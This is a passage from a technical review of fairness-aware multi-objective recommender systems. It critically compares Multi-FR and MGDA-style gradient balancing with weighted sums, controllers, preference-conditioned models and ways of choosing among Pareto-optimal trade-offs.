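The scale of the disparity scores is also unclear. Consumer disparity adds up the squared gap in NDCG between men and women over ten list lengths, so the base model's score of 1.3580 implies a typical gap of √0.1358 = 0.37. That is larger than the average NDCG of 0.26, and would require one gender to receive almost no relevant recommendations. The scores probably include scaling that the formula omits. Systems can still be compared if the scaling was the same for all of them, but readers cannot tell from the scores how unequal the recommendations were in practice.

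Other details raise doubts about exactly what the researchers ran. *Balancing Fairness in Multi-stakeholder Recommendation via Multi-Objective Optimization* (Wu, 2021), the lead researcher's master's thesis, describes an earlier version of Multi-FR whose producer target gives every group an equal share of exposure. The journal article describes a different target, yet its producer disparities match those in the thesis to four decimal places, so at least one description of the target must be wrong. The researchers also say they dropped all ratings below four out of five, but they list 100,458 interactions for MovieLens100K, which had only 100,000 ratings before filtering.

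The thesis compares Multi-FR with FairBandit rather than TFROM. FairBandit is based on the Spotify research by Mehrotra and colleagues. In the MovieLens100K test, it came closer to Multi-FR on consumer disparity, scoring 1.0923 against Multi-FR's 0.9877. It was also slightly more accurate than Multi-FR, with a recall of 0.2070 against 0.2055.

### What the tests leave out

MGDA guarantees only Pareto stationarity, and beating three rivals does not show how much further a system could improve.

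Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, propose a way to measure this balance. They use consumers' recorded interactions to build a frontier of the best achievable combinations of relevance and fairness to individual items. They choose a point on the frontier that reflects how much fairness should matter, and measure each system's distance from it. In their example, model A has the highest average of the two scores (0.55, against 0.50 for model C), but C is much closer to the middle of the frontier (0.38 away, against 0.58 for A). Applied to Multi-FR, this method could show how much accuracy and item fairness could still improve, but it would not measure fairness to consumers.

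The main tests use only one attribute on each side, so they do not show how well Multi-FR balances all four fairness losses. Wu and colleagues trained with all four only to measure training time, and report no accuracy or fairness results for those runs. They acknowledge that the system does not address people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women. They also use items in place of producers, and say they would like to collect data on actual producers, such as film producers. A studio with one neglected film and ten popular ones may need no help, but Multi-FR cannot take this into account.

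It is also unclear how fairness to consumers and fairness to producers affect each other. In the thesis, Wu observes that training for fairness to one side sometimes helped the other and sometimes harmed it. The main results cannot show how often each happened, because every Multi-FR run in them trains for both.

### How long training takes

Wu and colleagues timed Multi-FR with BPRMF and different numbers of fairness losses. Every run also included the accuracy loss.

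| Fairness losses | MovieLens100K | MovieLens1M | Last.fm sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer | 11 minutes | 3.1 hours | 19.3 hours |
| One producer | 6 minutes | 2.5 hours | 15.1 hours |
| One of each | 15 minutes | 5.4 hours | 28.4 hours |
| Two consumer, one producer | 19 minutes | 6.6 hours | 34.2 hours |
| Two of each | 20 minutes | 7.2 hours | 45.9 hours |

Training on the Last.fm sample with all four fairness losses took 165,288 seconds, or about 46 hours. If this is the time for one run, the five runs needed to select a solution would take more than nine days. The researchers used Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics processors, which date from 2016, so current hardware would be much faster.

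Training time rises steeply with the size of the data. The Last.fm sample has about ten times as many interactions as MovieLens100K, but training with four fairness losses took 136 times as long. The main reason is probably that the smooth ranks are calculated by comparing pairs of items, and the Last.fm sample has 33 times as many pairs and 20 times as many consumers. A platform with millions of items would have to calculate the fairness losses on a small selection of them.

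The researchers conclude that each additional loss adds less time than the one before. This is true of the MovieLens runs in the table, but on Last.fm the third loss added about six hours and the fourth about 12. It is also unclear what the fourth loss, the second producer loss, measured on Last.fm, because it is supposed to compare genres and the description of the Last.fm data lists none.

The researchers give no time for the base model alone, so how much time fairness adds is unknown. They also give no times for the re-rankers.

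### Tests by other researchers

The journal article had 74 citations in the Scopus database by March 2026, but citations don't show that anyone has replicated its results. Replication matters in this field because published methods are often hard to reproduce. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) examined 15 methods for making recommendations fairer to consumers and could reproduce only eight.

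Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of Multi-FR, comparing it with their own method, ITFR, on fairness between pairs of consumer and item groups. They used film ratings from MovieLens, news article clicks from Tenrec, and a different set of Last.fm data. The table shows results for lists of 20 before and after adding Multi-FR to matrix factorisation. The unfairness scores are coefficients of variation, which divide the spread in recall between groups by the average.

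| Data | NDCG | Unfairness between consumer groups | Unfairness between item groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.361 → 0.359 | 0.0892 → 0.0887 | 0.193 → 0.188 |
| Tenrec | 0.175 → 0.174 | 0.0453 → 0.0429 | 0.119 → 0.112 |
| Last.fm | 0.166 → 0.163 | 0.0762 → 0.0720 | 0.337 → 0.366 |

These results support the claim that Multi-FR reduces accuracy only slightly. NDCG fell by about 1% or less on all three datasets. Consumer groups also became more equal on all three, but only by 1–6%, much less than in the original tests. Item groups became slightly more equal on MovieLens and Tenrec and less equal on Last.fm.

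The item results do not contradict the original ones, because Wang and colleagues measured recall for each group, not exposure. A system can give jazz more exposure while showing it to people who dislike it. The consumer results are a better test, since both teams measured the quality of people's recommendation lists, although one used recall and the other NDCG.

ITFR did much better on these measures. It gives each pair of groups, such as women and horror films, its own accuracy loss. It then puts more weight on pairs whose training would most help the pairs with the largest losses. It estimates this help from the dot products of the pairs' gradients. It also limits the range of relevance scores so that one group's items cannot score consistently higher than another's. On MovieLens, it reduced unfairness across all pairs from 0.203 to 0.065, while Multi-FR reached only 0.198 with almost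 the same NDCG. However, ITFR's developers chose measures that matched its training goal, which gave it the same advantage Multi-FR had in its own tests.

Wu's thesis suggested adding the platform as a third party, and other researchers have since done so. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) presents a framework that balances the platform's interests with those of consumers and items. Multi-FR could include the platform's revenue as another loss, but MGDA would then set the weight on revenue at each step.

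## Is gradient balancing better than a weighted sum?

A weighted sum adds the losses with fixed weights, so training has a single objective. Gradient balancing methods such as MGDA recompute the weights at every training step. They can save engineers a long search for good weights, and in some problems they reach balanced solutions that no weighted sum can find. But no study has convincingly shown that they balance consumers and producers better than a well-tuned weighted sum.

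### Why engineers might avoid fixed weights

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for using MGDA in Multi-FR. The first is that finding good weights for a weighted sum takes a long time. With accuracy and four fairness losses, there are 126 ways to choose positive weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1. Multi-FR took 46 hours to train with these five losses on the Last.fm sample, and at that speed, trying all 126 combinations on one processor would take about eight months. Each weighted-sum run would be faster, because it needs one backward pass through the model instead of one for each loss, but Multi-FR needs only five runs.

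The second reason is that the best weights may change during training. However, a loss's influence can change even when its weight is fixed. For example, if the producer loss is a squared gap in exposure, its gradient is proportional to the gap, so the gradient is four times as large when the gap is 0.4 as when it is 0.1.

MGDA also avoids a search over weights only if the platform accepts the trade-off it happens to reach. Engineers can get other solutions by changing the random seed, but Huang, Lian and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems* that these tend to lie close together.

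PE-LTR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019 for online shopping, balances clicks against sales value. It builds on MGDA but gives engineers more control by letting them set a minimum weight for each objective. They try several sets of minimums and choose among the resulting trade-offs.

Minimum weights can remove MGDA's guarantee that every loss falls, and engineers again have to search for suitable numbers. In the earlier example, where the accuracy gradient was (2, 0) and the producer gradient was (−1, 1), MGDA gave accuracy a weight of 0.4 and both losses fell. If an engineer required a weight of at least 0.6 for accuracy, the combined vector would be (0.8, 0.4). The accuracy loss would fall at a rate of 1.6, but the producer loss would rise at a rate of 0.4. Any minimum above 0.5 would make the producer loss rise.

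### Multi-FR against a grid of fixed weights

To test whether MGDA was worth using, Wu and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model with fixed weights. They combined accuracy with either the consumer or the producer fairness loss, and tried different pairs of weights, each summing to 1. On all three datasets, Multi-FR's results formed a curve that was clearly better than the fixed-weight results.

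The comparison favours Multi-FR because each fixed-weight result is an average of five runs, while each Multi-FR result is a single run selected from five. If the two methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five runs would still beat the average of five by about 0.012. Multi-FR's advantage may be smaller than this because its runs are selected based on the largest loss, not directly on the plotted scores, but the comparison is still uneven.

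The grid may also have missed the best weights. In an early version of the work, the accuracy loss was far larger than the fairness loss. If the accuracy gradient were 100 times as long as the fairness gradient, it would still be about 11 times as long after weighting accuracy by 0.1 and fairness by 0.9. The weighted gradients would be equally long only at an accuracy weight of about 0.01, which a grid with steps of 0.1 would skip.

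There is also a mathematical reason to expect a smaller difference. At a point where MGDA converges, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the sum of the losses with those same weights also has zero gradient there. Training on that weighted sum can therefore converge to the same point, if that point is a local minimum of the sum.

The test used only two losses, so it doesn't cover the case that matters most for Multi-FR, where accuracy, consumer fairness and producer fairness all conflict. Searching for fixed weights also takes more computation in that case, so MGDA could be more useful there than it was in the test.

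### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose a platform can choose among three systems. The first loss measures unfairness to consumers and the second measures unfairness to producers.

| System | Consumer loss | Producer loss | Average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose A has a consumer loss of 0 and a producer loss of 1, B has the reverse, and C has a loss of 0.6 on both. C is Pareto optimal among the three, because neither A nor B is at least as good on both losses. But minimizing a weighted sum never selects C. If the consumer loss has weight w and the producer loss has weight 1 − w, A scores 1 − w, B scores w and C scores 0.6. For any w from 0 to 1, at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or less.

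The same thing can happen when training can move smoothly between systems. Suppose the Pareto frontier is a curve from A through C to B. Moving from C towards either end lowers the average loss, so gradient descent on the weighted sum would move away from C. MGDA can stop at C because no small step from there lowers both losses. A frontier that bulges outwards like this is called non-convex.

Choosing between models at random can remove the problem. If the platform picks A or B with equal probability at each visit, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.5, both lower than C's. Hu and colleagues propose this for neural networks in general, using a random number drawn independently of the input to choose between two models. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the two models' losses. If every such mixture is available, the frontier has no outward bulges and weighted sums can reach every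 point on it.

The calculation is exact when the objectives are linear in the policy, meaning that they are averages over the rankings it might draw. Expected list quality and expected exposure are both linear. Squared distance from target exposure is not, but mixing works even better for it. In the earlier shop with two equally deserving items, alternating between the two orders meets the target exposures exactly, which neither fixed order does.

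However, a platform can't use a weighted sum to choose how to mix the systems. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them have the same average loss. If the weight on the consumer loss rises slightly, A becomes the best choice, and if it falls slightly, B does. Engineers therefore have to set the proportions of the mixture directly.

Some random policies can't produce every mixture of rankings. A Plackett–Luce policy, for example, can't reliably keep one firm's item between two equally relevant items from another firm. A system such as Multi-FR could therefore have a non-convex frontier even though its rankings are random.

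Another way to reach C is to minimise the larger of the two losses instead of their average. This is the idea behind Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each loss by a weight and minimises the largest result. The largest loss has a kink wherever two losses change places, so a smooth version replaces it with

smooth maximum = μ × ln(Σ over losses of e^(loss / μ))

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. With μ = 0.1, C scores 0.67 and the other two score 1.00, so training would choose C. With μ = 2, C scores 1.99 and the others 1.95, so the formula behaves like an ordinary average and C loses again.

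Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization also adapts the loss weights during training. With μ = 0.1 and losses of 0.6 and 0.5, it gives the larger loss 73% of the weight. It takes less compute than MGDA because it needs only one backward pass, but engineers must still put the losses on comparable scales and choose μ.

### How often the gap matters

Hu and colleagues worked out exactly when weighted sums miss solutions in a simple linear network that predicts several quantities from the same data. All the predictions pass through a shared layer too narrow to fit every task perfectly. If the shared layer is a single number, the possible outcomes for k tasks form 2^(k − 1) curved surfaces. Balanced solutions can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach.

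Weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal solution in this model only if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. With two tasks, this is always possible. If the sign of each correlation were an independent coin toss, the chance of meeting this condition would be one in two for three tasks and one in 64 for five.

In this model, methods such as MGDA therefore have an advantage only with three or more tasks. Multi-FR's test used two losses, so it is poorly suited to detecting that advantage, although the theory does not apply directly to recommenders.

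Hu and colleagues also tested the theory on data from robot arms, predicting three of seven torques with a shared layer of width one. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights for the weighted sum, and the solutions clustered around models that did well on only one or two of the three tasks. MGDA and a faster variant found more balanced solutions from several random starting points. Both methods used the full dataset at every step, which avoids the bias that small batches introduce into MGDA's weights.

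This shows that a weighted sum can fail on real data, but only for a very small linear model. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the model can fit all of them perfectly and any positive weights will work. Recommender embeddings usually have dozens of dimensions, but that doesn't guarantee the same result. Accuracy and fairness losses push the same relevance scores in conflicting directions, so a wider embedding may not minimize them all.

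### When simple weights do as well

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared tuned weighted sums with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and set the weights by varying the share of French examples in the training batches from 10% to 90%. All five methods produced models on the same trade-off frontier as the weighted sums. In most runs, the five methods' weights barely changed, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

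The results for French and Romanian were less favourable to the special methods. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on new text for both languages. The special methods chose nearly equal weights and did considerably worse on new text, although they were on the frontier for the training data. A method can balance the training losses and still generalise poorly. This matters for recommenders too, because small consumer groups and niche items have little data.

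Gradient balancing also takes more computing time. Training with separate gradients cut the speed from about 12 steps a second to five. When Xin and colleagues used a weighted sum and spent the extra computing time on a network four times as deep, it did better on both languages for every weighting they tried.

Poorly tuned baselines may explain some of the gains that other papers report. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates could change the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Repeating each experiment with several seeds, as in Multi-FR's test, does not correct for poor tuning.

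Kurin and colleagues went further and added up the losses with equal weights, without any tuning. They used standard methods to prevent overfitting, such as stopping training early or penalising large parameters. In tests on digit recognition, 40 facial attributes, street scenes and robot control, no special method was consistently better than this simple sum. With 50 robot tasks, the sum took about 15 hours to train, while MGDA and PCGrad took more than a week.

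Kurin and colleagues suggest that special optimisers may help mainly by preventing overfitting. MGDA can stop at points where the total loss could still fall, which has an effect similar to stopping training early. In the facial attributes test, the simple sum drove the training loss for each task close to its minimum, so the tasks did not conflict much, and the difficulty was predicting well on new images.

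Fairness and accuracy can conflict even when the model trains well, because giving more exposure to an item that is relevant to nobody lowers list quality. Equal weights also have no special meaning when one loss measures list quality and another measures squared exposure. These studies are therefore better evidence for tuned weights than for equal weights in recommendation. Kurin and colleagues leave open whether a simple sum does worse in other settings.

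The results also do not contradict the theory. Xin and colleagues cite a proof that fixed weights can reach the whole frontier when every loss is convex, but their translation networks do not meet that condition. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody has yet explained why weighted sums work so well for such networks.

AutoScale (2025) uses gradient measurements to choose fixed weights, then trains with an ordinary weighted sum. It chooses the weights to give the tasks' gradients similar lengths, among other properties. This could avoid much of the search for weights without having to balance gradients throughout training.

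### Controlling accuracy directly

Huang and colleagues developed MoRec, which adds up the losses but adjusts the weight on accuracy automatically. Its four objectives are accuracy, revenue, fairness between categories of items, and alignment, which means keeping the popularity of recommended items close to that of the items in the training data.

MoRec pursues revenue, fairness and alignment by changing which examples the model trains on. For revenue, it samples interactions in proportion to the item's price. For fairness, it checks the model on validation data after each pass and samples more from the category with the largest loss. For alignment, it samples more from popularity bands that the model recommends too rarely and less from those it recommends too often. The loss for each example stays the same, so engineers don't need a smooth formula for fairness.

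A controller borrowed from industrial engineering, where similar devices keep a machine at a set temperature or speed, then sets the weight on accuracy:

error = target accuracy loss − current accuracy loss

accuracy weight = P / (1 + e^error) − I × (sum of all errors so far) + minimum weight

The constants P and I set how strongly the controller responds to current and past errors, respectively. In the experiments, P was 0.01 and I was 0.001. Suppose the target loss is 0.20 and the current loss is 0.30. The first term is then 0.0052, compared with 0.0050 when there is no error. But if the loss stays at 0.30 for 1,000 batches, the second term adds 0.1 to the weight. The controller therefore responds much more to lasting errors than to a single unusual batch.

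Huang and colleagues tested MoRec on Amazon reviews of electronics and films, and on purchases of Xbox games by 154,210 players. They took two trained base recommenders, a matrix factorisation model (MF) and SASRec, and trained them further. They produced at least six solutions for each method. A solution counted as valid if it kept at least 97% of the base model's accuracy, and they reported the valid solution with the highest average improvement across all four objectives.

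The table shows that average improvement. A dash means no solution was valid. PEMTL is a version of MGDA that takes a preference vector, a list of numbers describing how the engineer wants to balance the objectives.

| Data and recommender | Fixed weights | MGDA | PEMTL | MoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, MF | 32% | – | 18% | 43% |
| Films, MF | 12% | – | 30% | 34% |
| Xbox, MF | – | – | – | 84% |
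| Electronics, SASRec | 7% | – | 15% | 51% |
| Films, SASRec | – | – | −13% | 31% |
| Xbox, SASRec | – | 4% | −18% | 37% |

MoRec produced a valid solution in all six tests, fixed weights in three and MGDA in one. EPO, another method that takes preference vectors, also produced a valid solution in only one. This is good evidence that MoRec's controller protects accuracy, which neither fixed weights nor MGDA does reliably.

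The average improvement is harder to interpret. On Xbox with matrix factorisation, accuracy fell by 2.8% and price-weighted accuracy, the measure of revenue, rose by 8%. The share of players with a successful recommendation in the worst-served category rose from 3.3% to 12.0%, an increase of 265%. Most of the 84% average comes from this one gain, and the percentage is so large partly because the starting value was low.

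The methods also trained on different losses. MoRec's sampling rules directly targeted the worst-served category and the popularity measure used in the test. The other methods used proxies, such as the correlation between an item's category and its predicted score. Their lower fairness scores may therefore be due to a poor choice of loss rather than a poor way of combining losses.

Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison while developing MoRec. They first tried preference vectors and minimum bounds like PE-LTR's within MoRec's sampling framework. Neither showed any advantage over a simple weighted sum, so they chose the sum. They suggest that sampling makes the objectives' gradients more alike, because every objective uses the same kind of loss on a different mix of examples. If so, the finding may not apply to Multi-FR, whose accuracy and exposure losses have very different forms.

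In a further test on the electronics data, most solutions lost more than 3% of accuracy when the controller was replaced with other ways of combining the objectives. When the controller was kept but a price-weighted loss replaced the sampling, revenue results remained competitive, while a substitute loss for fairness did worse. The sampling therefore seems to matter most for objectives that are hard to write as a smooth loss.

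MoRec still requires tuning. Engineers must choose a target accuracy loss, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 in these tests, and weights for the other objectives. But a target is easier to relate to a business requirement than a weight. MoRec's experiments did not include fairness between groups of consumers, so they cannot show whether the controller would balance both sides of a marketplace.

### Recent recommenders use both approaches

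Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, use MoCo, the version of MGDA that corrects for noisy gradients. Their system, CPFR, applies an unusual standard of fairness to consumers. It estimates how much each person's data helps to train the model and groups people by this contribution. Groups that contribute more should get recommendations at least as good as those for groups that contribute less, and people within a group should get recommendations of similar quality. Zhang and colleagues say that this standard should not push the quality of anyone's recommendations below a reasonable minimum, since people may have little data because they are new or value their privacy.

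Despite using MoCo, CPFR still has weights to tune:

total loss = accuracy loss + λ₁ × inequality within groups + λ₂ × violations of the order between groups

Zhang and colleagues tried ten values for each of the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, on MovieLens data, making 100 combinations. Accuracy was highest with λ₁ at 0.01 and λ₂ at zero. Strong fairness settings reduced NDCG by about 5–10%.

The CPFR experiments compare it with an ordinary recommender and three other fairness methods, and the ablation study changes only how CPFR divides people into groups. Neither compares MoCo with fixed weights, so any benefit could come from the new fairness losses and not from MoCo.

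It is also unclear how MoCo and the two weights work together. Multiplying a loss by a larger number normally makes MGDA improve that loss less relative to the others. In CPFR, however, raising λ₁ or λ₂ improved the corresponding kind of fairness, as it would in an ordinary weighted sum. Training the same model with the same λ values but without MoCo would show whether MoCo makes any difference.

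*When Popularity Fails* (Raj, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain weighted sum to help less popular items. Its system, FA-BUHS, builds artificial consumer histories that contain more items from the long tail, the many items that few people choose. It also trains a second model to predict group attributes from the embeddings, and penalises the recommender when those predictions are accurate. Two fixed weights, one for consumer embeddings and one for item embeddings, set the strength of this penalty.

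On MovieLens, where the item groups were film genres, a weight of 0.001 gave the best balance. The main measure of fairness between genres rose from 0.34 to 0.69, and the researchers reported that accuracy fell by 2.1%. With a weight of 0.1, training became unstable, and both fairness (0.53) and accuracy were lower than with 0.001. A badly chosen weight can therefore reduce both fairness and accuracy, instead of just favouring one over the other.

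Much of the improvement came from the artificial histories, just as changing the training examples played a large part in MoRec. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted sum may miss parts of a non-convex frontier, but they do not test whether a gradient balancing method would do better.

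## How should one trade-off be chosen from many?

Training with different weights or random seeds gives a platform several systems, each better than the others at something. Pareto optimality is not enough to choose between them, because a Pareto optimal system can still give consumers or producers almost no benefit. For example, if a platform sorts every list by relevance alone and no items tie, any change that gives neglected producers more exposure makes at least one consumer's list less relevant. The system is therefore Pareto optimal even if most producers get no exposure.

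Tomita and Yokoyama (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, give a small example of the same problem for services such as dating and job sites, where a match happens only if both people want it. Suppose two job seekers want to work for the same employer, who would accept the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. The employer always considers the top name on its list and considers the second name half the time. If the site always puts the first job seeker on top, the first can expect 1.00 matches and the second 0.25. If it always puts the second on top, each can expect 0.50. Both policies are Pareto optimal, and so is every mixture of the two, because moving one person up moves the other down. They also prove that a policy with the most matches overall is always Pareto optimal, however unevenly it distributes them.

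### Least misery and ideal points

Least misery picks the system whose largest loss is smallest. Wu and colleagues used this rule to choose one of Multi-FR's five training runs. The rule's weakness is that its choice depends on the units of each loss.

| System | Accuracy loss | Unfairness | Larger of the two | Unfairness × 10 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
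| B | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

A wins in the original units. If an engineer multiplies the unfairness loss by ten, B wins, although the recommendations haven't changed. When one loss is always larger, as the accuracy loss appears to have been in an early version of Multi-FR, the other has no effect on the choice. Rampisela and colleagues raise the same objection to using the worse of a system's relevance and fairness scores to rank it against other systems.

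Engineers can rescale each loss so that the best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1, but the result depends on which candidates they include. With only A and B, the two tie. Adding a third system can break the tie even though that system doesn't win. B wins if the third system has an accuracy loss of 0.90 and unfairness of 0.01, and A wins if it has an accuracy loss of 0.59 and unfairness of 1.00.

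Another rule picks the system closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value of every objective. Its choice also depends on the units and on what counts as ideal. If the ideal is zero for both losses, A is 0.61 away and B is 0.65 away, so the rule picks A. If the ideal is the best value among the candidates, 0.60 and 0.02, A is 0.08 away and B is 0.05 away, so it picks B. B's slightly higher accuracy loss counts for more when distance is measured from zero, because squaring magnifies differences between large numbers.

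Rampisela and colleagues object that the theoretical ideal may be impossible to reach. For example, if a consumer has only three relevant items left to discover, no top-ten list can be more than 30% relevant. They prefer to measure the distance from a combination of scores that some set of recommendations could achieve.

### Nash social welfare

Nash social welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those utilities, which Do and colleagues used for re-ranking. With two parties, a change increases the product if it raises one party's utility by a larger factor than it lowers the other's. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect how systems compare. Measuring one party's utility in pence instead of pounds multiplies every system's product by 100, so the order of the systems stays the same.

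The choice of zero point for each utility can still change which option wins. If utility is 1 minus the loss, A scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and B scores 0.35 × 0.98 = 0.34, so A wins. But if the current system has an unfairness of 0.15 and the platform counts only the reduction from that level, A scores 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and B scores 0.35 × 0.13 = 0.05, so B wins.

The table shows how different rules would treat the two job seekers.

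| Rule | First job seeker | Second job seeker | Total matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matches | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Compromise (α = 0.25) | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Nash social welfare | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Least misery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Nash social welfare gives each person the top place half the time. The first job seeker still expects twice as many matches as the second, because the employer prefers them. Nash social welfare is the only policy in the table without envy, meaning that nobody would expect more matches if they had someone else's places in the lists. Under the first rule, the second job seeker would envy the first, because they would expect 0.50 matches with the first's places. Under least misery, the first would envy the second, because they would expect 1.00 with the second's places.

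Tomita and Yokoyama apply this idea to sites where people on both sides receive recommendation lists. The lists shown to one side determine how visible people on the other side are, so the algorithm keeps one side's lists fixed and adjusts the other side's lists to increase the product of expected matches for the people who appear in them. It then swaps the sides and repeats. Each adjustment is a Frank–Wolfe step, in which extra visibility counts twice as much for someone with half as many expected matches.

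If each side's lists are the best possible given the other's, and people look only at the top name, nobody envies anyone. For longer lists, Tomita and Yokoyama prove that envy is small if everyone has enough close substitutes. The algorithm converged in all their experiments, but they do not prove that it will find such lists.

The results below are averages over ten trials of a simulated dating site with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. Everyone's tastes were independent.

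| How the site builds its lists | Expected matches | Envious pairs, larger side | Envious pairs, smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the recipient's own preferences | 78.9 | 892.9 | 267.2 |
| By the chance of mutual interest | 132.9 | 71.2 | 9.3 |
| To maximise total matches | 136.4 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| To maximise Nash social welfare | 136.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Nash social welfare almost eliminated envy and reduced matches by only 0.3%. This was an easy case, however, because tastes were independent and few people competed for the same partners. Based on Greenwood and colleagues' model, fairness would probably reduce matches more if tastes were similar. Envy still stayed low in the hardest case, where everyone agreed about who was most attractive. On average, only 2.5 of the 5,550 possible pairs on the larger side were envious.

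A platform that would accept some envy in return for more matches can instead maximise

welfare = (1/α) × Σ over people of (expected matches)^α

With α = 1, this is the total number of matches, and as α approaches 0, the best policy approaches the one that maximises Nash social welfare. Varying α gives the platform a range of policies between these two extremes, but the platform still has to choose a value. The compromise in the job-seeker table uses α = 0.25.

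### One model for many trade-offs

Weighted sums and MGDA normally produce one trade-off per training run. To avoid repeated runs, engineers can give the model a vector of preference weights as an input alongside the consumer's history. They vary this vector at random during training so that the finished model can respond to any choice of weights.

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called MoFIR. It treats recommendation as a sequence of actions with two separate rewards. One is the share of the list that gets a positive response, and the other depends on the share that comes from the less popular 80% of items. An "actor" network chooses the lists, and a "critic" network predicts the long-run reward for each objective. Training repeats these steps:

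1. Draw a random pair of weights, recommend lists using those weights, and store the consumer's responses and both rewards.
2. Take a batch of stored interactions and draw several more pairs of weights.
3. For every pair, train the critic to predict both rewards, then adjust the actor to increase their weighted total.

Because the model trains on the same interactions with different weights, it learns to produce different lists for different weights. But it still maximises a weighted sum, so it can miss parts of a non-convex Pareto frontier.

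The published fairness reward probably contains a mistake. It uses the larger of 80% and the list's share of less popular items, so only lists above 80% would earn anything extra. Ge and colleagues say they want to discourage excessive promotion of these items, which would require the smaller of the two.

MoFIR was tested on films from MovieLens, products from the review site Ciao and purchases from the marketplace Etsy. The table shows NDCG for lists of 20 and, in brackets, the share of recommendations that went to the most popular 20% of items.

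| Weight on relevance | MovieLens | Ciao | Etsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.147 (100%) | 0.058 (81%) | 0.198 (82%) |
| 0.5 | 0.144 (89%) | 0.035 (34%) | 0.098 (64%) |
| 0.1 | 0.016 (23%) | 0.016 (17%) | 0.044 (23%) |

A single trained model can produce a wide range of outcomes, but the weights are hard to interpret. Equal weights reduced NDCG by 2% on MovieLens, 40% on Ciao and 51% on Etsy. An engineer therefore has to try several settings and compare the results before choosing the one that fits the platform's priorities.

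On the Ciao and Etsy datasets, MoFIR with equal weights was more accurate and less concentrated on popular items than a version of Multi-FR based on NGCF. This is weak evidence that MoFIR's training method finds better trade-offs, because MoFIR also uses the order of each consumer's past choices, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge helps accuracy. LIRD, another sequence-based recommender but without a fairness objective, had an NDCG of 0.138 on Etsy, compared with 0.076 for NGCF. The paper's Multi-FR results also appear to contain a copying error, since in eight of nine cases the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, exactly match those of a base model without Multi-FR. All the tests used recorded data, and none measured fairness to consumers.

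A similar model has run on a live site, though not to balance fairness. Wilm, Normann and Stepprath (2024) developed MultiTRON for the German online shop OTTO and describe it in *Pareto Front Approximation for Multi-Objective Session-Based Recommender Systems*. It predicts a shopper's next action from the products they clicked during the current visit, and balances clicks against orders. OTTO earns money from clicks on sponsored products, while its sales departments want more orders.

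During training, MultiTRON draws random weights from a distribution that favours lopsided pairs, adds them to the input and minimises

click weight × click loss + order weight × order loss + λ × coverage penalty

The coverage penalty is lowest when the two weighted losses are equal. If clicks have a weight of 0.8 and orders 0.2, the penalty pushes the click loss towards a quarter of the order loss. This discourages the model from making nearly the same compromise for every set of weights.

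Wilm and colleagues measured coverage by hypervolume, the area between the model's frontier and a fixed point with poor scores on both objectives. On OTTO's data, which includes 195 million clicks for training, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.02 to 1 increased the hypervolume by 1.4%. On Diginetica, the smallest dataset, the same change reduced it by 6%. The paper includes no test without the penalty, so the penalty's full effect is unclear.

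Covering many trade-offs reduced accuracy little, if at all. Compared with a model trained only for clicks, the model with all the weight on clicks had 2.2% lower recall on Diginetica, 1.1% lower recall on a second dataset and 2.8% higher recall on OTTO. It also took no longer to train.

For the live test, the researchers trained the model on data from May 2024. The next week, they used different weights to make recommendations for each of four groups of shoppers. Weights with a lower order loss in offline tests led to more orders per visit, and those with a lower click loss led to more clicks. Engineers could therefore use the offline frontier to predict whether orders and clicks would rise or fall. The result supports the use of preference inputs in general, but fairness to producers may be harder to control because it depends on exposure across many lists.

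### Measuring the distance from the best achievable frontier

A curve of trained models shows which trade-offs those models offer, but not how much better a different system could be. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, introduced the frontier method that could show how much Multi-FR might still improve. It has five steps:

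1. Start with the most relevant lists possible, using the items each consumer went on to choose. Fill any spare places with the items that have appeared least often.
2. Replace the most frequently recommended item in one person's list with one that has little or no exposure, in a way that loses as little relevance as possible.
3. Record relevance and fairness, and repeat step 2 until appearances are as equal as possible.
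4. Travel a fraction α of the way along the resulting frontier, starting from the most relevant end. This gives the reference point.
5. Measure each system's straight-line distance from that point. The closest system is best.

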